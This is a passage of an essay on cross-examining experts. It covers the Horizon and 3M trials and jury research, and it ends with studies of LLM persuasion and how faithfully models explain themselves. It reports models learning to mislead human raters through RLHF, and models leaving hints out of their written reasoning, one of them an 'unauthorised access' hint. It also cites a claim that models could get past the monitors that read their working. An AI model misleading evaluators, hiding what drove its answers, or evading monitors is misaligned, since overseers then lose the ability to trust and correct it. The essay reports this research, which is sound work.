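Seema Misra, who ran a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, went on trial in October 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. Having her own computing expert, Charles McLachlan, put her in a much better position than most defendants. But he saw only part of the data and could do little more than suggest what might have gone wrong. The jury heard about one known bug, which had affected a branch in Falkirk. A Fujitsu engineer testified that he had found no sign of it at Misra's branch. The jury convicted her of theft, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

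Three days before the trial began, a Post Office lawyer received a Fujitsu note about another bug, which made shortfalls disappear from some branches' screens without correcting the accounts. Misra's lawyers never saw the note. The bug was in a newer version of Horizon, so it didn't explain her losses, but the note would have given her expert a documented case of Horizon showing sub-postmasters the wrong figures.

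The records came out when 555 claimants, most of them sub-postmasters, sued the Post Office. The Post Office resisted handing over Fujitsu's Known Error Log, but the claimants' expert eventually studied it along with thousands of other fault reports. These documented bugs that had caused false shortfalls, sometimes over several years. The evidence also established that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust".

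The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, largely because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. In 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed most of the rest.

Reforming the rule on computer evidence has taken longer. In 2021 Paul Marshall, the barrister who had represented Misra on appeal, joined a group of computer scientists and lawyers in proposing that anyone relying on a computer record should routinely disclose its known faults. The defendant would no longer have to guess which fault to ask about. The presumption was still the law when the Ministry of Justice invited evidence on changing it between January and April 2025.

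### An expert's ChatGPT logs

In a Texas trial in 2026, lawyers obtained the damaging records before the jury reached a verdict. The case concerned a January 2020 explosion that killed three people at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston. A hose had leaked flammable gas, which ignited when an employee switched on the lights. Survivors sued 3M, saying it had failed to service the factory's gas detection system properly.

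3M hired the engineer Josh Autenrieth of Knighthawk Engineering to write an independent report. He charged $475 an hour, and the 30-page report cost $90,000, according to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026). One of the survivors' lawyers noticed a five-page "citation overlay" that looked AI-generated among the papers 3M's side handed over. The lawyers paused Autenrieth's deposition for three hours while he collected about 350 pages of ChatGPT logs.

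Koebler (2026) quoted some of the prompts in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*. Autenrieth had asked for help to "create an exceptional expert witness report defending the standard of care at 3M" that would "show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion at Watson Grinding". He had also uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?" Even jurors who knew nothing about gas detectors could see that a supposedly independent expert had chosen his conclusion in advance, and perhaps didn't recognise the equipment he was writing about.

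3M tried to disqualify its own expert, Autenrieth, so the survivors' lawyers called him to the stand themselves. The lawyers claimed that ChatGPT had written more than 80% of his report, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*. Autenrieth admitted that ChatGPT had produced most of the report but maintained that he was qualified to testify, Irish Legal News reports. Without the logs, he could have presented every sentence as his own professional judgment, and the lawyers would have had trouble proving otherwise.

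In August 2026 the jury found 3M 30% responsible and awarded 24 survivors $61.5 million, a total given by Arnold & Itkin, one of the law firms that represented them. 3M denies responsibility and plans to appeal. It says neither the evidence nor the law supports the verdict, according to Neural IT, a litigation services company.

The verdict doesn't show how much the logs mattered, because other juries have reached different conclusions about the same explosion. In November 2025 a jury put 3M's share of the blame at 49%, The Texas Lawbook reported. In May 2026 another jury unanimously cleared 3M and blamed Watson Grinding alone (Casady, 2026, *3M Cleared in Houston Explosion Trial*). The plaintiffs in that case were six business owners, and their evidence may have differed.

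The May jury had reached the conclusion that Autenrieth asked ChatGPT to support. His prompts are a good reason to ignore his report, but they don't show that 3M was at fault, because an expert can decide on an answer before looking at the evidence and still be right.

### Whether experts must hand over their prompts

Autenrieth still had his logs and produced them within hours. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell*, the two sides have argued for more than a year about whether an expert must disclose her prompts.

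The foundation, an environmental group, is suing Shell over pollution risks at a fuel terminal in New Haven, Connecticut. Its expert is Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard. She and a research assistant had far more of Shell's documents than they could easily read, so they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the relevant ones. Oreskes testified that she had used AI "as a sieve", according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026).

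Using a model to select documents for an expert can bias her opinion without her knowing. Suppose the model is prompted to find documents in which Shell staff discuss flood risks, and it leaves out those in which they describe repairs. The expert may give an honest and accurate account of everything she read and still be wrong about what the company did. Asking her about the missing documents won't help, because she never saw them. A lawyer who has the prompt can see what the model was instructed to find, and can run the prompt again on some of the documents to check what the model leaves out.

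In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered the foundation to hand over the expert's AI prompts. He reasoned that an expert's methodology is "fair ground for discovery" and that narrowing down the documents was part of her methodology. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) describes the order as apparently the first of its kind from a US federal court.

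The foundation objected that the two sides had agreed to protect experts' notes and drafts, and that Shell had never made a formal request. It also argued that the judge had applied a broader disclosure rule than the one for experts. Shell replied that AI was "not entitled to any special, unwritten discovery rules", as eDiscovery Today's *Enviro Group Can't Delay* (2026) reports. District Judge Vernon Oliver paused the order while he considered the objections.

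In November 2026 he rejected all of them. He agreed with Farrish and added that prompts used to choose an expert's documents are part of the basis for her opinions. Experts already have to set out that basis in their reports, so on this reasoning they should disclose such prompts even if the other side doesn't ask. The foundation has until 18 December 2026 to comply.

The foundation may not have much to hand over. It told Shell in August 2025 that nobody had stored the experimental prompts, and later argued that the order demanded material that did not exist, according to E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI*. Farrish saw some reason to think more might exist, since the research assistant had mentioned prompts in a sworn statement. Minerva26 reports that no complete record of the prompts exists.

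Mayer Brown warns that rulings like this could be expensive, because lawyers may demand every draft prompt and discarded experiment. Such rulings could also encourage experts to keep fewer records. Careful experts may well start deleting their logs if saving everything exposes them to hostile questions about 350 pages, while an expert who saves nothing faces only a complaint about missing files. To prevent this, courts would have to make losing the records at least as damaging to an expert as producing them.

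So far, the dispute has been entirely about access. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o missed an important document or that Oreskes's conclusions are wrong.

### What the successful challenges had in common

The 2010 and 2019 Horizon trials are the closest thing to a controlled comparison. In both, an expert for the sub-postmasters argued that the software could create false shortfalls, but only the 2019 expert had Fujitsu's fault records. The 2019 claimants also had outside funding and hundreds of examples to draw on, and a judge decided their case without a jury. Still, McLachlan, the 2010 expert, had been asking for more data, so the missing records probably explain much of the difference in outcome.

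| Case | What the questioner had | What the witness could still say | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misra's trial, 2010 | Part of the data from her branch | Nothing points to a fault there | Conviction, later quashed |
| *R v JP*, 2015 | Scientific reviews that stayed out of evidence | The reviews are wrong | Conviction |
| Sub-postmasters' civil case, 2019 | Fujitsu's own fault records | Very little | Judge ruled that the original Horizon was not robust |
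| Watson Grinding trial, August 2026 | The expert's own ChatGPT logs | ChatGPT wrote it, but I am qualified | 3M found 30% responsible |

In both successful challenges, the witness's side had made the damaging records while doing the work, before anyone asked about them in court, so they were hard to explain away. Autenrieth had typed the prompt himself, so he couldn't dismiss it as someone's opinion, as the fingerprint examiner could with an American review. The Post Office could hardly maintain that Horizon was sound when Fujitsu's engineers had written down its faults.

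Someone also had to recognise what the records meant. In the Horizon litigation, a computing expert did this by working through thousands of technical reports. The lawyer in the Watson Grinding case needed only to notice that a five-page document read like AI writing and ask for the logs. The prompts in those logs were plain enough for any juror to understand, unlike the reliability scores that both attorneys and mock jurors failed to understand in the experiments.

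Two successes do not establish a rule, particularly since both became famous for their dramatic endings. Lawyers presumably often obtain an expert's files and find nothing useful, and those cases rarely make the news.

It is also unclear how a sound expert would fare. A careful engineer might ask ChatGPT for the strongest case that 3M was blameless, then for the strongest case against it, and check both against the evidence. A lawyer could then read the jury only the first prompt. If such records damage good experts as badly as poor ones, disclosure makes jurors sceptical of experts in general instead of sensitive to their quality.

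## Do confident and fluent experts win under questioning?

The fingerprint examiner in *R v JP* was senior and completely certain. Neither fact shows how often he names the wrong person, but a magistrate who can't compare fingerprints himself may rely on the examiner's seniority and certainty because he needs some basis for judging the evidence.

When people can't judge what an expert is saying, they tend to judge the expert instead, by experience, credentials, confidence or how easily the explanation flows. Psychologists call these signs cues. Relying on them often works, because people who know a subject usually talk about it more easily than people who don't. It fails when an expert is confident and fluent but wrong. Cross-examination ought to expose such experts, but only if the questions give jurors better evidence of accuracy than the cues do.

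### Experience against testing

Scientific tests of a forensic method are a much better guide to its accuracy than how long an examiner has used it. *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness* (Koehler, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2016) examined which of the two matters to jurors.

In the first experiment described in Palo Alto University's *Experience Trumps Science in Influencing Jurors*, people read an online trial summary of about 700 words, which included a cross-examination of the examiner. The case involved either a bite mark or a fingerprint. The summaries varied in whether the examiner was very experienced, whether scientists had tested the technique, and whether the technology was sophisticated. According to the extracts, readers found the evidence stronger if the technique had passed scientific tests and if the examiner was experienced, but only experience also affected their judgments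 of guilt.

In the second, more realistic experiment, jurors and other adults eligible for jury service watched one of eight filmed versions of the fingerprint trial and then deliberated. Experience still made the evidence seem stronger, but testing no longer made a difference. Deliberation hardly changed what people thought of the evidence, although nearly one in five changed their verdict, almost always from guilty to not guilty.

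Experience and credentials predict accuracy poorly, and this seems to be true in forensic science too. One likely reason is that examiners seldom learn when they have made a mistake, so they can repeat the same error for years. Preferring an experienced examiner can still be reasonable. Koehler and colleagues suggest that jurors may think fingerprint analysis works well when a skilled examiner does it. The experienced examiner in the experiment had several advantages at once, so we can't tell which part of experience impressed people.

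The filmed trial seems to be one of three experiments that Schweitzer reported to the US Department of Justice in *Communicating Forensic Science* (2015). His most persistent finding was that jurors relied on the expert's experience and on how certain the expert claimed to be. Luther's *Demystifying the Thoughts of a Juror during Expert Testimony*, a blog post from the biotechnology company Promega, says the project involved 876 residents of Phoenix, Arizona, in juries of six to eight.

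Luther also reports that juries convicted three times as often when the expert said the defendant was definitely the source of the evidence as when the expert called the evidence consistent with the defendant. The two statements make different claims, so this gap doesn't show that jurors reward confidence. Evidence "consistent with" one man may be consistent with many others, so jurors should convict less often when they hear that wording. Springer, a research assistant at CSAFE, describes research in which convictions stayed about the same however strongly the expert worded a match. Jurors may respond more to the claim that two samples match than to how forcefully the expert makes it.

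In Schweitzer's first experiment, an expert's experience raised jurors' opinion of the evidence but did not change their verdicts (Martin and Moore, 2018, *Study of Juror Judgments*).

In some versions of Schweitzer's third experiment, the expert conceded that forensic identifications can be mistaken. This weakened the bite-mark evidence but made the fingerprint evidence more credible. Schweitzer thought the difference might come from jurors' prior beliefs about the two methods. If people already trust fingerprints, an examiner who admits that mistakes happen may just seem honest, so a lawyer who draws out that admission could end up helping the witness.

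Jurors also learn little from a general admission of this kind, because they probably already knew that some examiners are sometimes wrong. In the proficiency-test experiments by Crozier and colleagues, jurors convicted less often when they heard that the particular examiner in the case had a poor record.

### Sounding too sure

Confidence can also make an expert less believable, even if nobody shows that the expert is wrong. Cramer, Brodsky and DeCoster tested this in *Expert Witness Confidence and Juror Personality* (2009). They filmed actors playing an expert who testifies at a sentencing hearing that a convicted murderer will probably be violent again. The actors gave the same evidence with low, medium or high confidence.

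The unconfident expert had a quivering voice, lost track and asked the lawyer to repeat questions. The moderately confident one spoke steadily and said "I am reasonably certain". The highly confident one talked loudly and fast, leaned forward and said "I am certain".

Each of 299 psychology students watched one film. They rated the moderately confident expert most credible, the highly confident expert a fairly close second, and the nervous expert a distant third. They found the highly confident expert, who was loud, less trustworthy and less likeable than the moderately confident one, but did not see him as significantly more confident. They may therefore have been reacting more to his pushiness than to his certainty, in which case an expert who calmly said "I am certain" might not have lost credibility.

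The low rating for the nervous expert matters more for cross-examination. An expert who stammers through sound evidence loses far more credibility than one who seems overconfident, so a lawyer who can rattle an inexperienced witness has good reason to try, whether or not the science is sound. The students' sentencing recommendations depended on how trustworthy and knowledgeable they found the expert. Once the researchers controlled for those ratings, how confident the expert seemed made no further difference.

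### Knowledge and clear explanations

To test whether jurors care how much an expert knows, Parrott and colleagues (2015), in *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge*, filmed real forensic psychologists testifying in the same kind of sentencing hearing. In one version, the expert had stronger credentials and more relevant experience, explained the case more clearly and was very self-assured. In the other, the same expert seemed less knowledgeable.

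The 136 students who watched rated the better expert as only slightly more knowledgeable than the weaker one, at 39.8 versus 36.0 on a scale from 5 to 50. They were no more likely to agree with the better expert about the defendant's future violence, or to follow that expert's testimony when choosing a sentence. They also liked the better expert less, by about four points out of 50. That expert said "as far as I know I've never been wrong", which would put most people off.

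Parrott and colleagues suspect that jurors assume anyone a court accepts as an expert knows enough, and give little weight to any knowledge beyond that. But each student saw only one expert. They might have cared more about the difference in knowledge if a knowledgeable expert had contradicted a weaker one, since Salerno's juries did better when they could compare two scientists.

Fluency is easier to vary without changing anything else. Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025), in *The Message or the Messenger*, ran three online experiments with 1,853 people, based on a real case in which a highway patrol officer killed a student. An expert testified that DNA on the victim's car door belonged to the defendant. In the third experiment, the researchers rewrote the testimony in a more muddled style, so that the expert sounded less confident, spoke less smoothly and kept saying "like". The conclusion,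 the reasons for it and the length (about 850 words) stayed the same.

| Version of the testimony | Satisfaction with the explanation, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Clear and confident | 6.06 |
| Muddled and hesitant | 5.67 |

People who read the clear version also rated the expert's general expertise about a third of a point higher. They had learned nothing more about what the expert knew, so the difference came entirely from delivery. But the two groups' verdicts did not differ significantly.

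Gittings and colleagues still think delivery can affect verdicts indirectly. The clearer version raised the expert's perceived expertise, and people who thought more highly of the expert were more likely to vote guilty. The evidence for the second link is weaker because the researchers randomly assigned the testimony but not people's opinions of the expert. People who already thought the officer guilty may have thought more highly of the expert because the expert agreed with them. The same problem affects the first experiment's finding that the odds of a guilty vote were nearly twice as high for each extra point of satisfaction.

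The muddled version also still scored a fairly high 5.67 out of 7, so a truly incoherent expert might have changed some verdicts. On current evidence, confidence, credentials and fluency reliably change what jurors think of an expert but only occasionally change their verdict. Verdicts also depend on the rest of the evidence, and when a case rests almost entirely on an expert, as JP's did, there is less other evidence to weaken the effect.

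### When confidence backfires

None of these experts were confronted with proof that they were wrong. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) added such proof, but used ordinary witnesses instead of experts.

*Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes a study of how a witness's confidence affects whether people believe the testimony. In the first experiment, 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript about a theft on a campus. The witness was either absolutely sure of the testimony or admitted some uncertainty. In half the versions, the witness also mistakenly said that the thief left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said. Students believed the confident witness more than the uncertain one when there was no mistake, but less when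 there was.

In the second experiment, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an uncertain one. At first they found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they preferred the uncertain witness.

These people were judging the witnesses' calibration. If a witness swears to something and turns out to be wrong, people also discount everything else the witness was sure about. They have less reason to do that when the witness had only said "I think it was about nine", which already allowed for a mistake. After two more experiments with opposing witnesses to a car accident, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney refined the idea in 2008, concluding that credibility depends on whether the witnesses' beliefs were justified.

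Judging calibration seems to take some maturity. In the four experiments in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, children aged five and six used speakers' confidence and accuracy to decide whom to trust, but only adults trusted a speaker less when the speaker's confidence did not match their accuracy.

This is the best evidence for Wigmore's side. If people punish confident witnesses for their mistakes, bluffing is risky, and a lawyer needs to find only one confident statement that is plainly false to discredit the witness.

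But that tactic could also work against a sound expert. The witnesses to the car accident lost credibility over an error that had nothing to do with the accident, and an expert who confidently gives the wrong year for a conference paper could lose it in the same way. Jurors do learn something from a slip about how the expert uses the word "certain", but if lawyers can find slips as easily in good testimony as in bad, jurors will become sceptical of expert testimony in general.

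The mistakes were also very easy to see, since anyone can understand that a witness was wrong about when a thief left. But an expert's mistake may be in a statistical method, and the expert is often the person best placed to recognise it.

### Paying to find out

In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested what happens when mistakes are harder to discover. They asked people to guess strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. After a first guess, each person received advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen a full-length picture, and could then change the guess. Better guesses improved the chance of winning $100.

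The researchers controlled the adviser's confidence and accuracy separately. Confident advisers said they were 95% sure on average, and unconfident ones 30%. Advisers gave their answers in ten-pound bands. Accurate advisers got the first five photographs right, while inaccurate advisers got all five wrong by two to four bands.

People rated the adviser's credibility afterwards, but Sah and colleagues also measured how far the advice moved them:

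persuasiveness = |final guess − first guess| ÷ |advice − first guess|

Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, is advised 190 and settles on 180 has moved 30 of the 40 pounds, which gives a score of 0.75. A score of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely.

In the first study, 184 people saw the correct weight after each of the first five photographs. They rated the confident, accurate adviser highest, at 4.00 out of 5, and the confident, inaccurate adviser lowest, at 2.23. The unsure, inaccurate adviser got 2.84. As in Tenney's experiments, confidence raised the ratings of advisers who were right and lowered the ratings of those who were wrong.

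The second study involved 377 people in three groups. One group learned after each photograph how accurate the adviser had been, and another never found out. People in the third group could buy this information before each photograph for one lottery ticket, out of a maximum of two they could win on it.

| Feedback on accuracy | Persuasiveness of confident advisers | Persuasiveness of unconfident advisers | Difference |
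|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.09 (not significant) |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Without feedback, people moved almost all the way to whatever a confident adviser said. They moved about as far for accurate advisers (0.77) as for inaccurate ones (0.79), because they had only the advisers' confidence to judge them by.

People who could buy feedback did so on about 22% of occasions. Those with an unconfident adviser paid for it 1.58 times on average over the five photographs, compared with 0.63 times for those with a confident one. Someone who takes "95% sure" at face value sees little point in paying to check it. Confidence therefore helps a bad adviser both by persuading people and by discouraging them from looking for mistakes.

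People who never bought feedback moved 0.83 of the way towards a confident adviser and 0.42 of the way towards an unconfident one. The adviser's confidence made no difference among those who did buy it, but they may have been more careful people from the start. A single check cost half the maximum winnings, so refusing to buy one was often sensible. Checking expert advice can be expensive outside a laboratory too, and people there face the same temptation to skip it.

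### How likely must exposure be?

The ratings from the second study allow a rough estimate of when an adviser who is wrong gains by sounding sure. If nobody finds out about the mistake, people rate confident advisers 3.54 and unconfident ones 3.20, so sounding sure raises the rating by 0.34 points. If people see every mistake, they rate a wrong adviser 2.39 after a confident answer and 2.98 after an unsure one, so sounding sure lowers the rating by 0.59 points.

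Let *q* be the chance that the audience learns of the mistakes. On average, sounding sure pays as long as

0.34 × (1 − *q*) > 0.59 × *q*

which is true when *q* is below about 0.37. A wrong adviser who cares only about credibility should therefore bluff unless the audience has better than roughly a one-in-three chance of finding out. In the group that had to pay for feedback, only 35% of people with a confident adviser bought any.

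The exact figure shouldn't be applied outside the experiment, because it comes from students guessing weights and the exposed advisers had been wrong five times in a row. A single mistake would presumably do less damage, which would make bluffing safer still. But a doctor or engineer with a long career has more to lose from exposure than a fictional adviser does, which makes bluffing riskier for them.

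Credibility ratings may also overstate how much people penalise advisers for being confident and wrong. When feedback was free, people rated the confident, inaccurate adviser as less credible than the unconfident, inaccurate one, but the study found no sign that they followed the confident adviser's advice less. Inaccurate advisers as a group still moved people about halfway towards the wrong answer.

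In a trial, this condition means that confidence hurts an expert's credibility only if the jury learns that the expert was wrong about something they were sure of. Cross-examination can reveal such an error, but *q* stays close to zero if the lawyer only asks whether the expert might be mistaken. The lawyer needs an independent answer to compare with the expert's, such as a result on a test with known samples or a fault record that contradicts the testimony.

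### Fluency without effort

People usually have to learn about a subject before they can explain it clearly and at length, which is part of why fluency is a useful sign of knowledge. A language model writes just as fluently when its answer is wrong, so its fluency is a much weaker sign that the answer is right.

The closest experiment to a cross-examination of a confident and fluent expert is reported in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 1,242 Americans and had some of them take a ten-question quiz while chatting with either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. For each question, the researchers secretly told the chat partner to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

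Quiz takers had up to three minutes per question, and they and their partner each had to send at least two messages. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that its input "may or may not be helpful". Both quiz takers and human persuaders had a reason to try hard, because quiz takers earned bonuses for correct answers and the most successful human persuaders could win £10 on top of a £5 fee.

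Some questions gave a persuader plenty of room to invent things. One asked which civilisation lacked a written language, the Incan or the "Shiamesh". The Shiamesh never existed, but a quiz taker who hadn't heard of them could easily take that for a gap in their own knowledge. Others asked about the near future, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks, so nobody could look up the answer.

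The model persuaded people to choose the answer it argued for more often than the paid humans did, whether that answer was right or wrong. Its arguments for right answers made people more accurate than those who took the quiz alone, and its arguments for wrong answers made them less accurate.

These quiz takers were like Sah's no-feedback group. They could ask questions, but they learned the correct answers only after the quiz, so a partner that had misled them on the second question could still seem credible on the third. The experiment doesn't show whether being able to ask questions helped, because nobody received the same arguments without being able to reply. The model was also instructed to mislead. Most bad AI advice is probably just mistaken, though it can look the same to the reader.

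Persuasiveness can help the listener. Suppose a model's advice raises a person's accuracy by 12 percentage points on questions where the model is right, and lowers it by 12 points where the model is wrong. If the model is right 90% of the time, the person gains 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 12, or 9.6 points overall. A model that is twice as persuasive in both directions doubles both that gain and the harm on the questions it gets wrong. Someone who follows such a model will do well on average but will have trouble noticing when it is wrong.

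Researchers had seen this problem with earlier models. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si et al., 2024), 80 people checked factual claims using either a search engine or a model's explanations. People using the explanations were faster and about as accurate overall as those using search, but they relied too much on the explanations when the explanations were wrong.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) traced part of the problem to training. Developers often have people rate a model's answers, then train it to produce answers that would get high ratings. The researchers gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long texts and to programming problems. After this kind of training, people accepted more of its answers as correct, but the answers were not correct more often. The share of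 wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

Both studies tested old models, so their error rates are weak evidence about the models people use at the end of 2026. But the mechanism in Wen's experiment doesn't depend on a particular model. If raters can't spot a mistake, training on their ratings rewards a convincing wrong answer as much as a right one. Lawyers create a similar pressure on expert witnesses when they hire the ones juries like.

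Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, asked people to read a model's explanations and judge how likely its answers were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. A trial lawyer would recognise this effect, but a long answer from an expert also gives the other side more claims to check.

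In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss political issues with about 77,000 people in Britain. Special training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. The models became more persuasive largely by making more factual claims, and the methods that had this effect also tended to make the claims less accurate. An answer full of specific claims sounds knowledgeable, and few people check that many claims during a conversation.

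Political opinions aren't quite like expert advice, since a person can change their mind about a policy without anyone being able to show that they are now wrong. But the accuracy of the claims, measured separately, fell as persuasion rose. People in these conversations could have been worse off for treating the number of facts as a sign of reliability.

Steyvers and colleagues also found a partial remedy. A model has an internal measure of how likely its answer is, but its wording often fails to convey it. The researchers reworded the explanations to match this measure, so that uncertain answers sounded uncertain, as they would from a well-calibrated witness. People then became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This helps only as far as the internal measure is accurate, and a user who reads "I am sure" can't tell whether the developer has made this change.

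## What can questions reveal about a language model's answer?

Lawyers can sometimes catch even a fluent liar, for four reasons. Lying under oath is a crime, so the witness has something to lose. It takes effort to keep a false story consistent. Witnesses usually know something about how they reached their conclusions, and a lawyer can press them on it. The lawyer can also compare their testimony with what they said or wrote before.

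Threats of punishment hardly apply to a language model, and the reasons it gives are a poor guide to what produced its answer. Checking its answers against each other and against records is more useful, though for somewhat different reasons than in court.

### Penalties for lying

Punishing lies works only if someone can identify the liar. The law professor Chris Sanchirico made this point about perjury in *Evidence, Procedure, and the Upside of Cognitive Error* (2004). A court can threaten witnesses with ten months in prison for lying, but it has to work out who lied before it can send anyone there.

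A user can't fine or imprison a model, or carry out a threat typed into a chat. Developers can do something closer to penalizing it, by rewarding some answers during training and marking others down. But they also face Sanchirico's problem, because they can't mark down a bad answer unless someone spots it. When Wen and colleagues trained models on the ratings of people who missed mistakes, the models' wrong answers became more convincing.

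Most wrong answers from a model probably aren't lies. The fingerprint examiner in *R v JP* seems to have believed everything he said, so the threat of a longer sentence for perjury wouldn't have changed his testimony.

### Asking a model for its reasons

Suppose a homeowner gives a model three quotes for a new roof and asks which to accept. The model picks the first and gives that roofer's guarantee, the longest of the three, as the reason. The homeowner then pastes in the same quotes with a different one first, and the model picks that one, so the guarantee can't have settled the choice.

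An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the answer. The explanation about the guarantee was unfaithful, even if the first roofer did offer the longest one. An explanation can therefore be true and sensible without being faithful, and an answer can be bad even when its explanation is faithful.

People give unfaithful explanations too. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes 1977 experiments by Nisbett and Wilson in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that could not have been the real causes.

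Researchers can test a model's explanations by adding something to the prompt that could sway its answer, then checking whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023, and Anthropic followed their design in 2025 with two reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Anthropic's researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were bland, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. In others, the researchers told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system and gave it the answer. When a hint changed the model's choice, they checked whether its written working mentioned the hint.

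The working usually left out the hint, mentioning it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. For the group of hints that included the one about unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Working that left out the hint was also longer on average than working that mentioned it. This is a problem for users, who tend to trust longer explanations more.

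The percentages are rough. Later attempts to repeat the test suggest that they depend a good deal on who grades the transcripts, and newer models follow wrong hints less often, though they still follow some. Anthropic notes that the questions were easy enough to answer without much written reasoning. On a harder problem, a model may need to write down the steps it actually uses, which would make the real reason harder to leave out.

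### Can a model report on itself at all?

A hint is only one kind of influence, and a model might do better when asked directly about its internal activity. Lindsey (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. A model represents each piece of text it processes as a long list of numbers, which researchers call activations. Lindsey recorded the activations that go with a concept, such as text in capital letters, added them while the model was working on something else, and then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

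At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey describes failure as the norm and warns that models may make up the other details they give about the experience.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to cross-examination. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply as if the model had written it. In its next turn, the model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also added the activations for bread at an earlier point, the model said it had intended the word, even though it had never chosen it. Its answer depended on its internal state, so it wasn't simply guessing from the text.

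Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspected that models in such tests detect only that something is odd. They added trials in which the prompt's wording pushed the model towards a concept, with no injection into its activations. Four models often attributed the effect to an injection, even when instructed to distinguish the two. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. Its experiments altered the models' internal activity while keeping the visible text the same, and the results support a causal link between those changes and the models' reports.

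Even a correct report about a model's internal state may be weak evidence that the model can explain its answers. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave a model nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations during one of them, and asked which one. At the best setting, the fully pretrained model picked the right sentence 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. But a simple classifier trained on the activations scored 99.1%, so the disturbance was very easy to detect. A model that can report such a disturbance may still be unable to report why it recommended one medicine over another. The model's score also dropped to 37.7% when the disturbance came six layers later, so a failure at one setting doesn't prove that a model can't do the task.

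The most worrying result is that disturbing a model's activations can change what it does. Earlier researchers had found a pattern of activations linked to descriptions of pain. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, added this pattern to Qwen2.5-32B and offered the model a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp. The model deleted the photographs in at least 80% of trials, compared with at most 29% when the added pattern was linked to sadness.

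In 2,880 other trials, Ferrara asked the model whether anything had changed, and it never named the pain pattern. The information was in the model's activations, but ordinary questions didn't bring it out. A simple classifier reading the activations just before the report could tell the pain pattern from the sadness pattern almost perfectly. In smaller models, a little extra training was enough to produce correct reports on every new task.

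Ferrara's models date from 2024, and the most capable models in Lindsey's tests did best, so current models may report more. For now, asking a model "Why did you say that?" produces new text, which may contain a good argument. That argument is worth checking on its merits, but it is weak evidence of what produced the first answer.

### Asking again with something left out

A better way to find out what influenced an answer is to remove the suspected influence and ask again. No court can do this with a person. The fingerprint examiner knew another examiner's conclusion before he compared the prints, and nobody could make him forget it and start again.

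A user can do almost the same thing with a model. Suppose a user asks why their house is cold and pastes in an email from a neighbour who blames the boiler. The model gives the same explanation. The user can then open a new session and ask the same question without the email. Because answers vary a little by chance, it helps to run each version several times. If the model names the boiler as the cause in nine sessions out of ten with the email and two out of ten without it, the email influenced the answer, whatever reasons the model gave.

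This doesn't show that the answer is wrong, since the neighbour may know the boiler well. The user also has to guess which part of the prompt to remove. But it can reveal a bias that a witness would honestly deny, because it doesn't rely on the witness's own account.

To ask again in this way, the user needs a record of the exact prompt and access to the same version of the model, which developers often replace. Many products also add instructions that the user never sees, or carry over notes from earlier conversations. In the dispute over Naomi Oreskes's prompts, nobody seems to have kept a full set, so the other side may be unable to run her search again.

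Reasoning models leave another kind of record in their written working. Sanchirico argues that notes people make as memory aids are especially good evidence, because people lose track of them and can't destroy them all. The Post Office's case collapsed because of such records. A model's working looks similar, but the hint experiments show that it can omit what influenced the answer. OpenAI also says in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that models of this class could get past the monitors that read their working, and it bases this mostly on tests that instructed the models to try.

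### Keeping a false story straight

Sanchirico thinks questioning works on liars mainly because people have limited minds. An honest witness can remember what happened, but a liar has to invent details that fit everything they have said and everything the other side might be able to prove. Working memory holds about seven items for a few seconds, and it gets worse as people tire. Lawyers keep asking for more details because each one is another chance for the liar to slip. Sanchirico concedes that if a witness had a perfect mind, lying would be no harder than telling the truth, and questioning would stop working as a test.

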